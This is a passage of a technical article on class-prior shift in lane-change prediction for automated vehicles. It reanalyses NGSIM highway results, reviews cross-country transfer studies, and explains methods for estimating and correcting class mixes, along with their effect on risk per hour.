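| Balanced accuracy | No | Recall for each class | How well does it recognise the average class? |
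| Recall at a limited false positive rate | No with two classes; slightly with pooled classes | Scores and a limit | How many manoeuvres does it catch at an acceptable false positive rate? |
| Cost averaged over mixes | No, but it depends on the chosen range | Error rates or calibrated probabilities, a cost ratio and a range | How costly are its errors across the expected roads? |
| Missed lane changes and delay | No | Predictions in time order and labelled events | Does it warn of each lane change, and how soon? |
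| False alarms per lane-keeping stretch | Yes, through the length of the stretch | Predictions in time order | How often does it interrupt normal driving? |
| Waymo's average over path shapes | No, if the paths within each group stay the same | Paths with confidence scores | How well does it forecast each shape of path? |

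## A measured example on two American highways

In *Vehicle Behavior Prediction and Generalization Using Imbalanced Learning Techniques*, Westny, Frisk and Olofsson (2021) trained lane-change predictors on two short recordings of Californian traffic together, then trained on one highway and tested on the other. The recordings can be used to compare a balanced test with the class mix on the road. The models are old, but the paper gives enough detail to work out which errors the class mix can explain.

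### The recordings

Both recordings belong to NGSIM, date from 2005 and last 45 minutes each. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the US-101 site in Los Angeles as 640 m long, with five main lanes and an auxiliary lane that joins an on-ramp to an off-ramp. It describes the I-80 site near San Francisco as 500 m long, with six lanes and an on-ramp.

Westny and colleagues cut the tracks into four-second observations and labelled each one a lane change if the vehicle had changed lanes by the end of the next four seconds.

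| Road | Left changes | Lane keeping | Right changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 30,281 (3.3%) | 874,245 (94.6%) | 19,034 (2.1%) |
| I-80 | 48,284 (5.1%) | 882,017 (93.7%) | 10,938 (1.2%) |

The two highways have similar shares of lane keeping but differ greatly in the direction of lane changes. Left changes outnumber right changes by 1.6 to 1 on US-101 and by 4.4 to 1 on I-80. Westny and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the auxiliary lane on US-101, which drivers use both to enter and to leave. On I-80, drivers join from the ramp and move left, but the section has no exit that would lead others to move right.

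These percentages are not shares of driving time, because the researchers sampled lane changes more densely than lane keeping. At the NGSIM rate of roughly 24 lane changes per vehicle-hour, with a four-second horizon, only about 2.7% of moments would count as lane changes. The observations also overlap heavily. *Intention-aware Long Horizon Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles using Dual LSTM Networks* (2019) counted 914 successful lane changes on I-80, 694 of them to the left. The 10,938 right-change observations may therefore come from a few hundred manoeuvres.

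Other researchers have obtained quite different mixes from the same video. In the scenes that Asamoah and colleagues extracted, half of the central vehicles on I-80 change lanes, and left changes outnumber right changes by only 1.1 to 1. The team discarded records from ramps and auxiliary lanes, which probably removed many of the merges to the left.

### Training and testing on equal classes

The predictor takes as input 720 numbers describing the target vehicle and up to eight neighbours. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduces these to 512 numbers. A support vector machine, a classifier that places boundaries between classes, then uses the 512 numbers to predict a left lane change, lane keeping or a right lane change.

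To balance the training data without discarding most of the lane-keeping data, Westny and colleagues trained several copies of the model. They trained each copy on all the lane changes and a separate random sample of lane keeping, equal in size to the average of the two lane-change classes. The ensemble averages their outputs. One copy uses about 6% of the available lane-keeping data, and five copies together use about 27%.

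The researchers tested on a quarter of the vehicles, and also discarded lane-keeping examples from this test set until the classes were balanced. Accuracy rose from 81.9% with one copy to 83.3% with five, and adding more copies, up to twenty, hardly changed it. The full ensemble also recognised lane changes about half a second earlier than a single copy did.

### What the balanced test left out

To compare their model with others, Westny and colleagues used a sparser selection of lane changes from both roads. They balanced the classes again, but this time they also ran each model on the lane-keeping cases they had discarded. The best baseline was a recurrent network with social pooling, which combines the movements of neighbouring vehicles. It had an F1 of 0.945 but recognised only 82.6% of the discarded cases. At that rate, it would falsely report a lane change in about one of every six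 lane-keeping cases on the road.

The published F1 hides this partly because it pools left and right lane changes. In a test set with three equal classes, pooling makes positives twice as common as negatives. On such a set, a predictor that always reported a lane change would have a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

Westny and colleagues did not measure F1 at the natural class mix, but it can be estimated from their error rates. With a recall of 0.987, a false positive rate of 0.174 and 6% lane changes, the baseline's precision would be about 0.27 and its F1 about 0.42.

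Even this estimate is too favourable, because the published recall counts a miss only if it occurs within the last 1.5 seconds before the lane change. The recall over the whole horizon can be calculated from the precision. At a precision of 0.905, the network makes about 9.5 correct reports for every false one. It makes 0.174 false reports per lane-keeping case, and so about 1.66 correct ones. There are two lane-change cases for each lane-keeping case, so the network recognises about 83% of lane changes. It misses about 17 in 100, and the published recall counts only one of these.

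The last two columns of the table are calculated in the same way for all five models.

| Model | Published F1 | Discarded lane keeping recognised | F1 at 6% lane changes, published recall | F1 at 6% lane changes, all misses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network without neighbours | 0.915 | 69.8% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Autoencoder model | 0.927 | 75.4% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Convolutional network with social pooling | 0.931 | 77.6% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
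| Autoencoder model with lane and vehicle-type inputs | 0.934 | 77.7% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent network with social pooling | 0.945 | 82.6% | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The models rank in the same order, but the gaps between their scores widen. The published scores of the best and worst models are 0.03 apart, although the worst model raises nearly twice as many false alarms as the best. With 6% lane changes and all misses counted, the best model's F1 is about 40% higher than the worst model's.

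These estimates assume that the discarded lane-keeping cases resemble those in the test set, which is reasonable because the researchers discarded them at random. The estimates also depend on the assumed mix. If lane changes made up 2.7% of cases, as they would if measured by driving time, the best model's F1 would be only about 0.20. Finally, the estimates assume that the prior is not corrected. Correcting it would reduce false alarms but also lower recall somewhat.

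That trade-off also appears in a network trained without balancing, an existing trajectory predictor whose code Westny and colleagues ran. It recognised 99.6% of lane keeping, 59.8% of left changes and 43.1% of right changes, which they present as evidence that balancing is crucial. With 6% lane changes, however, those rates would give a precision of about 0.90 and an F1 of about 0.68, far above any model in the table. The comparison is rough because the predictor's code prepares the data differently. The unbalanced network also misses nearly half of the lane changes, which could make it a worse choice for a car that has to brake for them. Much of the difference between it and the balanced models may come from the threshold rather than from what they learned.

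### From one road to the other

For the cross-road tests, Westny and colleagues trained their model on one highway and tested it on the other. They tried a single model and an ensemble of five, each with and without "static" inputs, which are the vehicle's type and whether there are lanes to its left and right.

| Training → test road | Model | Recall, left | Recall, lane keeping | Recall, right | Accuracy |
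|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 → I-80 | Single copy | 0.852 | 0.343 | 0.926 | 0.708 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.823 | 0.474 | 0.933 | 0.743 |
| | Single copy, static inputs | 0.790 | 0.581 | 0.897 | 0.756 |
| | Ensemble, static inputs | 0.792 | 0.606 | 0.900 | 0.765 |
| I-80 → US-101 | Single copy | 0.793 | 0.788 | 0.659 | 0.744 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.797 | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.758 |
| | Single copy, static inputs | 0.683 | 0.883 | 0.606 | 0.725 |
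| | Ensemble, static inputs | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.606 | 0.738 |

The basic model trained on US-101 recognised only 34% of lane keeping on I-80 and classified the rest as lane changes. With the mix of classes in the I-80 recording, fewer than one in ten of its lane-change predictions would be correct.

The class mix of the test set cannot have caused this, because recall does not depend on it. The mix was also the same in both directions. Each accuracy in the table is almost exactly the average of the three recalls, so each class must have made up about a third of the cases.

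If only the class priors had differed between the two roads, the effects would have been much milder. With fixed error rates and a change from the US-101 mix to the I-80 mix, the odds that a left-change report is correct would rise by about 60%, and the odds for a right-change report would fall by about 44%.

### Possible causes

The training mix did not bias the US-101 model towards lane changes in general any more than the I-80 model, because lane keeping made up a third of each copy's training data on both roads. Only the split between left and right changes differed. Left changes made up about 41% of the US-101 training data and right changes 26%, compared with 54% and 12% for I-80.

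That difference fits one of the results, since the I-80 model had seen few right changes and recognised only 66% of those on US-101. Westny and colleagues also name the class distribution as a probable reason for the I-80 model's low lane-change recall on US-101. But the difference does not explain the US-101 model's failure on I-80. Correcting that model to equal priors would multiply the odds of lane keeping against a left change by 1.2, and against a right change by 0.8. These adjustments are small and partly cancel out. The US-101 model also recognised right changes better than left ones, although it had seen fewer of them.

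Too little variety in the lane-keeping examples is a more plausible contributor. Each copy of the model trained on only a small sample of these. Combining five copies raised lane-keeping recall on I-80 from 34% to 47% without changing the class mix, so some of the failure came from the examples that undersampling discarded.

The effect of the static inputs suggests that road layout matters. Adding them to the single copy raised lane-keeping recall on I-80 to 58%. Westny and colleagues suggest that knowing which neighbouring lanes exist helps the model, because a vehicle in an outermost lane can move in only one direction. When the model was trained on I-80 and tested on US-101, the same inputs made it predict lane keeping more often, and recall for left changes fell from 79% to 68%. Their explanation is that a missing neighbouring lane indicates lane keeping on I-80, but not necessarily on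 US-101, where drivers move in and out of the auxiliary lane. If so, the same input has a different meaning on each road, which violates the assumption behind class-prior shift.

The lane changes may also differ between the two roads, but the study does not compare their speed, duration or spacing. Measurement noise is another possible explanation. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) smoothed the tracks before analysing them, whereas Westny and colleagues relied on the autoencoder to suppress the noise. If the sideways positions were noisier on I-80, steady driving there could resemble the beginning of a lane change on US-101, but the study does not test this.

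These causes are hard to weigh because the researchers do not report results for a model trained and tested on the same single road. The basic model reached 81.9% accuracy after training on both roads, so some of the drop to 70.8% may reflect the smaller training set. Testing a US-101 model on other vehicles from US-101 would have separated the effect of the new road from the effect of having less data.

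### Later tests across countries

NGSIM covers a narrow range of traffic. *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway* (2021) points out that both sites were congested weaving sections, where joining and leaving vehicles cross paths, and that this limits how far findings about lane changes generalise. More recent studies have tested predictors over greater distances, but they differ in how much they controlled the class mix.

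*Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled comparison. It uses drone recordings from Germany (exiD) and Hong Kong. Each class has the same number of samples from both places, and there are twice as many lane-keeping samples as left or right changes. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues mirrored the Hong Kong data, because people there drive on the left, and excluded ramps and tighter curves. The table shows accuracy at a four-second horizon.

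| Test data | Trained on German data | Trained on Hong Kong data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4% | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Hong Kong | 71.9% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Germany, 20–30 m/s only | 86.8% | 79.5% | — |
| Hong Kong, 20–30 m/s only | 71.6% | 72.4% | — |

On the same test data, models trained in the other place scored about 3.5 percentage points lower in Germany and 3.7 lower in Hong Kong than models trained locally. The class mix cannot explain these differences, because it was the same everywhere. The abstract reports a larger drop for the German model, from 85.4% in Germany to 71.9% in Hong Kong, but most of that drop arises because the Hong Kong data are harder to predict, even for a model trained on them.

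De Cristofaro and colleagues then kept only samples at similar speeds, to check whether traffic conditions caused the difference. They conclude that the gap remained. It did for the German test data, where it grew to 7.4 points, but for Hong Kong it shrank to 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. They leave open whether driving style or the road scenes explain the remaining gap. The model trained on data from both places did at least as well on each as the local model, though it had twice as much training data.

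Other tests change the class mix along with everything else. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) trained seven models on I-80 and tested them on highD without retraining. Its own model's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 82.3%, and a transformer's fell from 96.5% to 78.3%.

The predictors probably did much worse on highD than these accuracies suggest. Overall recall equals accuracy in every row of the results, as expected if the averages weight each class by its frequency. With that weighting, the accuracy, precision and F1 on highD are consistent with a test set of about 84% lane keeping, compared with 69% on I-80. They also imply that the paper's own model recognised only about 7% of the lane changes on highD, down from 96%, and the transformer about 2%, down from 94%. A predictor that always reported lane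 keeping would have had an accuracy of about 84%, higher than any of the seven. The larger share of lane keeping on highD therefore made the transfer look better than it was. Such a large drop in lane-change recognition may come from a mismatch in how the two data sets were prepared, as well as from differences between American and German traffic.

Trajectory predictors show similar losses. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) tested an NGSIM-trained model on a merging section in China, where its average position error was 4.1 m over one second and 10.8 m over three. After fine-tuning on about 729 vehicles from a different Chinese site, the errors fell to 0.9 m and 2.5 m. Fine-tuning changed only how the model handles interactions and produces paths, while the part of the network that encodes each vehicle's past movement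 stayed fixed.

*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) tested transfer from highD to NGSIM in predicting the motion of groups of vehicles that follow one another. The baseline with the smallest speed error on highD had speed errors of 3.3 m/s on US-101 and 3.7 m/s on I-80, against about 1.3 m/s for the paper's own model. Because the task is vehicle following, the result suggests that even ordinary driving within a lane differs between the data sets. It also shows that the most accurate model on one road may be a poor choice for another.

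Differences between roads within one country can matter too. Shi and colleagues attribute their model's larger gain on exiD to its ramps. They argue that momentary speeds and gaps are enough on a straight road with regular traffic, but that where lanes begin and end, a predictor needs to track how those speeds and gaps change over time.

### Sensors and simulation

A predictor's input depends on the sensors as well as the drivers. In *Evaluating the Quality of Lane Change Event Detection*, Geurts, Hogema and colleagues tested an algorithm that finds a car's own lane changes after a drive, using its distance from the lane markings. They tuned it on an hour of dry daytime motorway driving in the Netherlands, where it reached an F1 of 0.99. It did significantly worse on trunk roads, where the camera system's confidence values for its measurements were also lower. Dutch trunk roads can have narrower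 lane markings than motorways. Rain made detection worse on motorways by day and on trunk roads by night, but not on motorways by night or trunk roads by day.

Most of the loss on trunk roads was in precision, so part of it could come from drivers changing lanes less often there. But recall also fell, and class-prior shift alone cannot explain that. The drop in recall and the weaker camera signal make a real change in the inputs likely. Geurts and colleagues recommend improving the detection of lane markings rather than tuning the algorithm further.

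Developers can choose the class mix in a simulation, so they could match the manoeuvre frequencies of any road, but the simulated manoeuvres may still look unlike real ones. TU Dortmund's *Comparison of Real and Simulation Data on Lane Change Prediction* describes real recordings as more varied but degraded by noise and by vehicles blocking one another from view, whereas simulated data are "ideal". A predictor trained only on clean tracks could mistake a noisy measurement of a steady car for the start of a lane change, even if its training data matched the road's class frequencies. The Dortmund project aims to find the best way to combine real and simulated data.

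## Detecting a changed class mix and correcting for it

A developer can correct a predictor's probabilities for a new road by replacing the training prior with the road's own, but this requires knowing the road's class mix. In many fields, the true classes become known late or never, so researchers have found ways to infer the mix from a predictor's outputs. A car can also measure the mix more directly, because its sensors usually show within seconds whether a neighbouring vehicle changed lanes.

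### Inferring the mix from the predictor's reports

The share of cases that the predictor labels as cut-ins is the simplest estimate of the true share of cut-ins, but it is usually wrong. If 5% of cases are cut-ins, a predictor with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 labels 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25% of cases as cut-ins.

A developer could choose a threshold at which misses and false alarms cancel out, but *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) finds that this works only while the class mix stays nearly the same. With 5% cut-ins and a TPR of 0.80, for example, the errors cancel at an FPR of about 1.05%. Raw counts then understate a change in the share of cut-ins. If the share rises to 10%, the predictor labels only 8.9% of cases as cut-ins, and if it falls to 1%, the predictor labels 1.8%.

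Class-prior shift leaves the error rates within each class unchanged, so the true share π can be calculated from the alarm rate:

alarm rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For an alarm rate of 9.25%, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%, the correct answer. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) traces the method back to at least the 1960s.

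The estimated cut-in share depends heavily on the false positive rate (FPR). If the true FPR on the new road is 6%, the alarm rate rises to 10.2%. A developer who still assumes 5% would estimate 6.1% cut-ins, although the share has not changed. Measurement error can have the same effect, because an FPR of 5% measured on 400 independent lane-keeping cases has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

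A stricter threshold makes the estimate more robust. At a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.005, the same proportional rise in the FPR, to 0.006, would change the estimate only from 5% to 5.2%. The best threshold for measuring the class mix may therefore miss too many cut-ins for use in driving.

Lipton and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation. From labelled test data, the developer fills a matrix C, in which each entry is the share of one actual manoeuvre that the predictor reports as a particular class. If q is the unknown class mix and μ contains the share of each report on the new road, then:

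μ = C q, so q = C⁻¹ μ

Suppose that 6.7% of reports on a new road are left changes and 5.1% are right changes. Solving the equations with the error rates from the invented confusion matrix at the start gives actual shares of about 6% and 4%, respectively.

The method works even if the predictor is biased or poorly calibrated, as long as the confusion matrix can be inverted. If the predictor cannot distinguish two manoeuvres at all, many class mixes would produce the same predicted shares, and the method fails. If it can barely distinguish them, small errors in the measured shares become large errors in the estimated class mix. Lipton and colleagues' error bound also becomes looser when a class is rare in the labelled data, as lane changes usually are.

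The same reasoning gives a test of whether the class mix has changed. Under class-prior shift with an invertible matrix, the shares of the predicted classes change if and only if the class mix does. A standard statistical test can therefore compare the predictions from the two roads. On images of handwritten digits, this test was almost as sensitive as one that used the true labels. Such tests assume independent cases, so a developer should use only one frame per vehicle.

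### Expectation-maximisation

Black-box shift estimation, in its basic form, uses only the reported classes. The expectation-maximisation algorithm of Saerens and colleagues uses the predicted probabilities, which contain more information. Alexandari and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Start by assuming that the road has the same class mix as the training data.
2. Correct the probabilities for every unlabelled case, using the current estimate of the road's mix.
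3. Average the corrected probabilities over all cases to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In an invented example, a predictor trained on equal classes gives each case a cut-in probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and these probabilities are calibrated for the training mix. On a road with 5% cut-ins, 14% of cases get 0.9 and 86% get 0.1, so the uncorrected probabilities average 21%. Recomputing the probabilities with 21% as the prior lowers the average to 12%. Repeating this step with each new average gives 9%, then 8%, and eventually the true 5%.

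The algorithm needs calibrated probabilities because it treats them as exact measures of the evidence. If the predictor were overconfident and gave 0.99 and 0.01 for the same cases, the estimate would settle at 13%. The corrected probability for a case in the higher group would be 0.94, although only 32% of these cases are cut-ins. Black-box shift estimation would still give 5%, because the overconfidence does not change which cases the predictor reports as cut-ins.

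Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the predictor on held-out data first. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all the network's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. They found that it often left average probabilities too high for some classes and too low for others. Adding a separate constant for each class corrected this. With this calibration, expectation-maximisation outperformed black-box shift estimation and a refined version of it on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans.

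They also prove that the likelihood the algorithm maximises has no local maxima below the global one, so a poor result cannot come from the algorithm getting stuck at one. However, if the training prior given to the algorithm differs from the predictor's average output on the training distribution, the algorithm will report a shift even when nothing has changed.

Lane-change predictors can be miscalibrated. In Kılınç and colleagues' tests, the expected calibration error for lane changing against lane keeping was 0.056 for one model and 0.093 for the other. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from predicted to observed frequencies, reduced these errors to 0.022 and 0.036 with little effect on accuracy.

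Expectation-maximisation tolerates one kind of change that black-box shift estimation does not. Drivers on a new road might give clear signals less often, while each signal still favours a lane change over lane keeping by the same factor as before. This changes the error rates but not the likelihood ratios. Tasche proves that, given enough data, expectation-maximisation still finds the correct class mix here. It failed to find the correct mix when he altered the likelihood ratios as well.

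### Counting what the neighbours did

A car that predicts lane changes over a five-second horizon can check each prediction within five seconds, if its sensors can still detect the other vehicle. It can therefore count lane changes directly, without relying on the predictor's error rates or calibration.

The main limitation is that one car records few lane changes. If lane changes occur independently, estimating their frequency with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 lane changes. At the *Atlas* rate of one every 84 seconds per vehicle, a car that always has six neighbours in view would need about 23 minutes, or 39 km at 100 km/h. If cut-ins make up 15% of lane changes, as cut-ins from the right did in highD, estimating their frequency equally precisely would take about two and a half hours.

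One car can therefore estimate the average mix for a journey but not for a short stretch of road. At 30 m/s, it crosses a 200 m link in under seven seconds and observes half a lane change on average.

Occlusion and lost tracks can bias the count. Suppose 6% of moments are followed by a lane change within five seconds, and the car loses track of 20% of vehicles at random times within that period. Counting the unresolved cases as lane keeping lowers the estimate to 5.4%. Discarding them raises it to 6.7%, because a lane change can be confirmed as soon as it happens, while confirming lane keeping takes the full five seconds.

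Dividing the number of lane changes by the total time for which vehicles were in view avoids both errors. Multiplying this rate by the horizon gives the approximate share of lane-change moments. But this assumes that losing a track is unrelated to the manoeuvre. A car that moves in front of a lorry may disappear from view because it changed lanes, and the tracking software may treat it as a new vehicle when it reappears. Such cases would make lane changes look rarer than they are.

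The vehicle's reaction to a prediction can also change the outcome. If the car brakes for a predicted cut-in, it may open a gap that leads the other driver to cut in, and the prediction is then recorded as correct even though the braking helped cause the cut-in. If the car closes the gap, a driver who was about to cut in may give up, and a prediction that was right about the driver's intention is counted as a false alarm.

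The count still describes the traffic around that car with its current software, but it can reinforce itself if a higher prior leads to more braking and the braking leads to more cut-ins. To measure this effect, developers could run the predictor on some drives without passing its output to the planner, then compare the frequency of cut-ins with that on normal drives.

### A fixed value, a map or a running estimate

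The simplest prior is a fixed global one, such as the overall class mix from the Stuttgart test cars. It has little sampling noise and works without a data connection, but it is wrong wherever the local mix differs. In the earlier example of a road just behind a merge, it gave a left-change probability of 0.08 when the correct value was 0.34.

A map can supply a different prior for each place. Wirthmüller and colleagues chose 200 m links for their *Atlas* because shorter ones gave noisier values and longer ones could not represent curves properly. They considered predicting the mix from road features but rejected the idea because too many local conditions interact. Germany has only about 13,000 km of highway, so they think measuring every link is more practical.

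The network has about 130,000 such links, counting both directions of travel. At 100 lane changes per link, the map would need 13 million lane changes, or more than seven months of data at the *Atlas* fleet's rate of 58,000 a day. Quiet roads would take longer. Wirthmüller and colleagues planned to process the data as they arrived and expected this to provide about ten times as much data.

A map also averages over conditions that change during the day or year. Wirthmüller and colleagues name the time of day, weekends, the weather and the position of the sun as possible influences on lane changes. Separate maps for rush hours and quiet periods would capture some of this variation, but each would be built from less data.

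A link with little data may have no recorded left changes. Its prior for left changes is then zero, which makes the corrected probability zero as well, even for a car that is already crossing the line. One remedy is to treat the global mix as additional data. If a link has 100 seconds of driving with no lane changes, adding 900 seconds at the global share of 6% gives a local prior of 5.4%. The global mix matters less as the link's own data accumulate. A Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class mixes, formalises this idea. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) combines one with expectation-maximisation, in versions for a complete data set and for a continuous stream.

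Running estimates follow the recent class mix. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) studies how to compute them when the true labels arrive after each prediction and when they never arrive. Without labels, the method applies black-box shift estimation to each case separately and then averages the results. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a case with an alarm gives an estimate of 112% cut-ins and a case without one gives −6%, so only the average over many cases is meaningful.

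The unlabelled estimate needs about 1,160 independent cases to reach a standard error of one percentage point when 5% of cases are cut-ins. Counting actual outcomes needs about 475, and errors in the assumed TPR and FPR do not affect the count. In a car, the unlabelled estimate is therefore mainly useful when outcomes are often hidden from view.

Averaging over a longer period reduces noise but adds delay. If the lane-change share suddenly doubles, a ten-minute average shows only half of the increase after five minutes. By then, a car travelling at 100 km/h is more than 8 km past the place where the mix changed. Baby and colleagues use algorithms that combine averages over different periods, so developers do not need to know in advance how quickly the mix will change. They prove that the additional loss compared with knowing the true mix is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee.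 In their experiments on images and text, accuracy was often 1 to 3% higher than with earlier methods.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) updates the prior from the predictor's own confident predictions, treating them as true labels. The method keeps the likelihood ratios fixed and adjusts only the decision threshold. The paper proves a bound on the loss for priors that change smoothly, and reports better F1 scores than other methods under simulated shifts on benchmark and medical data.

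However, confident predictions may not be representative of all cases. If the predictor is confident in 90% of lane-keeping cases but only 60% of lane changes, counting only the confident cases would put the lane-change share at 4.1% when it is really 6%. A car that can observe the actual outcomes has little reason to estimate the class mix this way.

| Source of the prior | Delay | Main errors |
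|---|---|---|
| Fixed global value | Until the next software or data update | Ignores place and time |
| Location map | Days to months | Few lane changes on quiet links; averages over time of day and weather |
| Running count of outcomes | Minutes to hours | Few lane changes per car; hidden outcomes; reactions to the car itself |
| Running estimate without labels | Longer than counting for the same precision | Outdated error rates or poor calibration |

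One way to combine these sources is to start from the map value and scale it up or down as the car counts more or fewer lane changes than expected from the map. This would account for unusually busy traffic while keeping the differences between places.

Kılınç and colleagues' recursive Bayesian filter also continuously updates a prior, but that prior describes one vehicle's intention rather than the road's class mix. In most of their tests, the filter looks back only 0.4 seconds, or ten frames, so its fixed transition probabilities move the prior only a little from its uniform starting point. At the *Atlas* frequency of lane changes and a four-second horizon, ten frames would change the prior from one third each to roughly 30% left changes, 40% lane keeping and 30% right changes. This is close to the balanced mix used to test the filter, but far from the mix on a highway. To use a map or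 running estimate, a developer would have to change the starting probabilities as well as the transition probabilities.

### Telling class-prior shift from other changes

Before correcting for a new class mix, a developer needs to know why it changed. Suppose drivers change lanes within five seconds in 24% of moments with a slow lorry ahead and in 4% of other moments. If there is a slow lorry ahead 10% of the time, lane changes follow 6% of all moments. On a road where there is a slow lorry ahead 35% of the time, they follow 11%. A calibrated predictor whose inputs include the lorry already gives the correct probabilities of 24% and 4% on both roads. Applying the prior correction would raise them to 38% and 7%, because it would count the effect of the lorries twice.

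The same problem could affect a location map. Wirthmüller and colleagues' earlier predictor uses the distance to the next highway approach as an input. If a map also raises the lane-change prior near approaches, some of the same information enters the forecast twice. Developers could avoid this by leaving location features out of the predictor or by training it with the map value as an input.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a test that separates different kinds of shift without labels. They use "covariate shift" for changes in the images themselves, such as those caused by a different scanner. The test has four steps:

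1. Compare the predictor's outputs on the new images with those on reference images, and do the same for general image features from a separate network.
2. If either comparison shows a significant difference, estimate the share of each class in the new data.
3. Resample the labelled reference images to match this estimated mix.
4. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute it to the class mix alone. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the predictor's outputs shows whether the mix has changed too.

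Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, using shifts they created by resampling the data. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, the test correctly identified 91% of the changes in class mix and 87% of the changes in the images. When the disease frequency and the proportion of women in the chest X-ray data changed together, it correctly identified 75% of these combined changes. They warn that applying a correction for class-prior shift to another kind of shift can severely damage calibration.

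These results may not carry over to driving. A change in traffic often alters both the class mix and the inputs, and successive observations are far less independent than images of different patients. The test also first estimates the class mix as if nothing else had changed, so a large change in the inputs could distort that estimate.

Tasche points out two simpler warning signs. If black-box shift estimation gives a share below 0% or above 100%, either the error rates are inaccurate or something other than the class mix has changed. Under pure class-prior shift, different classifiers, or different thresholds on the same classifier, should also give the same estimate. In the earlier example, where the false positive rate rose by a fifth, the looser threshold gave 6.1% and the stricter one 5.2%. With enough data, this disagreement would reveal the problem.

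A car that records outcomes can check the assumptions directly. If recall and the false positive rate are the same as in testing but the class mix differs, correcting the prior is reasonable. If the predicted probabilities still match the outcomes, so that about 24% of the cases given a 24% probability end in a lane change, the predictor is calibrated for the new road and needs no correction. If neither holds, the developer probably needs new training data. The car's influence on other drivers can distort these checks too, so they are most reliable on drives where the predictions do not affect the car's behaviour.

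### What correction cannot repair

Correcting the prior gives the predictor no new information. If a driver who is about to change lanes and one who is merely drifting produce the same inputs, they get the same probability under every prior. The correction can make that probability match the observed frequency, but only better inputs or a better model can distinguish the two drivers.

When the inputs themselves have changed, correcting for a class mix estimated from the predictor's outputs can make its errors worse. In the test by Westny and colleagues, a model trained on US-101 classified about two thirds of the lane keeping on I-80 as lane changes. At the I-80 class mix, it would report a lane change in about 67% of cases. If its recall and false positive rate for lane changes had been 0.85 and 0.18 on US-101, black-box shift estimation would put the share of lane changes on I-80 at about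 73%, when the actual share was 6%. Using that estimate as the new prior would make the model report even more false lane changes.

Counting the lane changes would have given a prior of about 6%, and correcting the balanced model with it would have removed many of the false reports. The corrected model would also have missed some real lane changes, because it still could not reliably distinguish them from lane keeping on that road.

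Even a correct adjustment can reduce recall when a manoeuvre becomes rarer. With 6% cut-ins and a score threshold of 2.0, the invented predictor with normally distributed scores has a precision of 70% and a recall of 84%. If the share of cut-ins falls to 3%, precision at the same threshold drops to 53%. Raising the threshold to 2.33 restores precision to 70%, but recall falls to 75%.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured a similar trade-off in a system that sorts written requests by intent and answers only when it is confident enough. They raised the share of requests that matched no known intent from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new class mix raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.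 With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 0.867, still below the target.

They also turned some of the system's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting could not help because the inputs contained no sign of the change. With 5% of these answers altered, recalibration on newly labelled data restored precision to 0.913, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. With 10% altered, no threshold met the target, so the system stopped answering.

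When a car's predictor is unsure about a possible cut-in, the planner still has to choose a speed and a gap. It cannot pass the case to a person, as a system that sorts requests can.

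## From prediction errors to risk on the road

A car that fails to predict a cut-in can often still avoid a crash by braking once the other vehicle is in its lane. A false warning can cause a crash if the car brakes hard and the driver behind is too close. To judge how dangerous a predictor's errors are, engineers need to know how often each kind of error occurs per hour of driving and what usually follows it. These hourly rates change with how common cut-ins are, even if recall stays the same.

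### Errors per hour

For missed cut-ins, the expected harm is a product of four factors:

harm per hour = cut-ins per hour × share missed × chance that a miss leads to a collision × average harm per collision

A predictor that misses 5% of cut-ins misses an average of 0.25 per hour on a road with 5 cut-ins per hour, and 1 per hour on a road with 20. If the missed cut-ins are equally dangerous on both roads, the expected harm per hour is four times as large on the second road.

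Needless braking has a similar formula:

harm per hour = false warnings per hour × chance that the car brakes hard × chance that another vehicle hits it × average harm per collision

False warnings occur while other vehicles keep their lane, which they do most of the time on either road, so the hourly rate of false warnings hardly depends on the number of cut-ins. The table uses an assumed rate of 12 an hour.

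| | 5 cut-ins an hour | 20 cut-ins an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Missed cut-ins per hour | 0.25 | 1 |
| False warnings per hour | 12 | 12 |
| Precision of warnings | 28% | 61% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Precision and F1 are much higher on the busier road, where the predictor does more harm.

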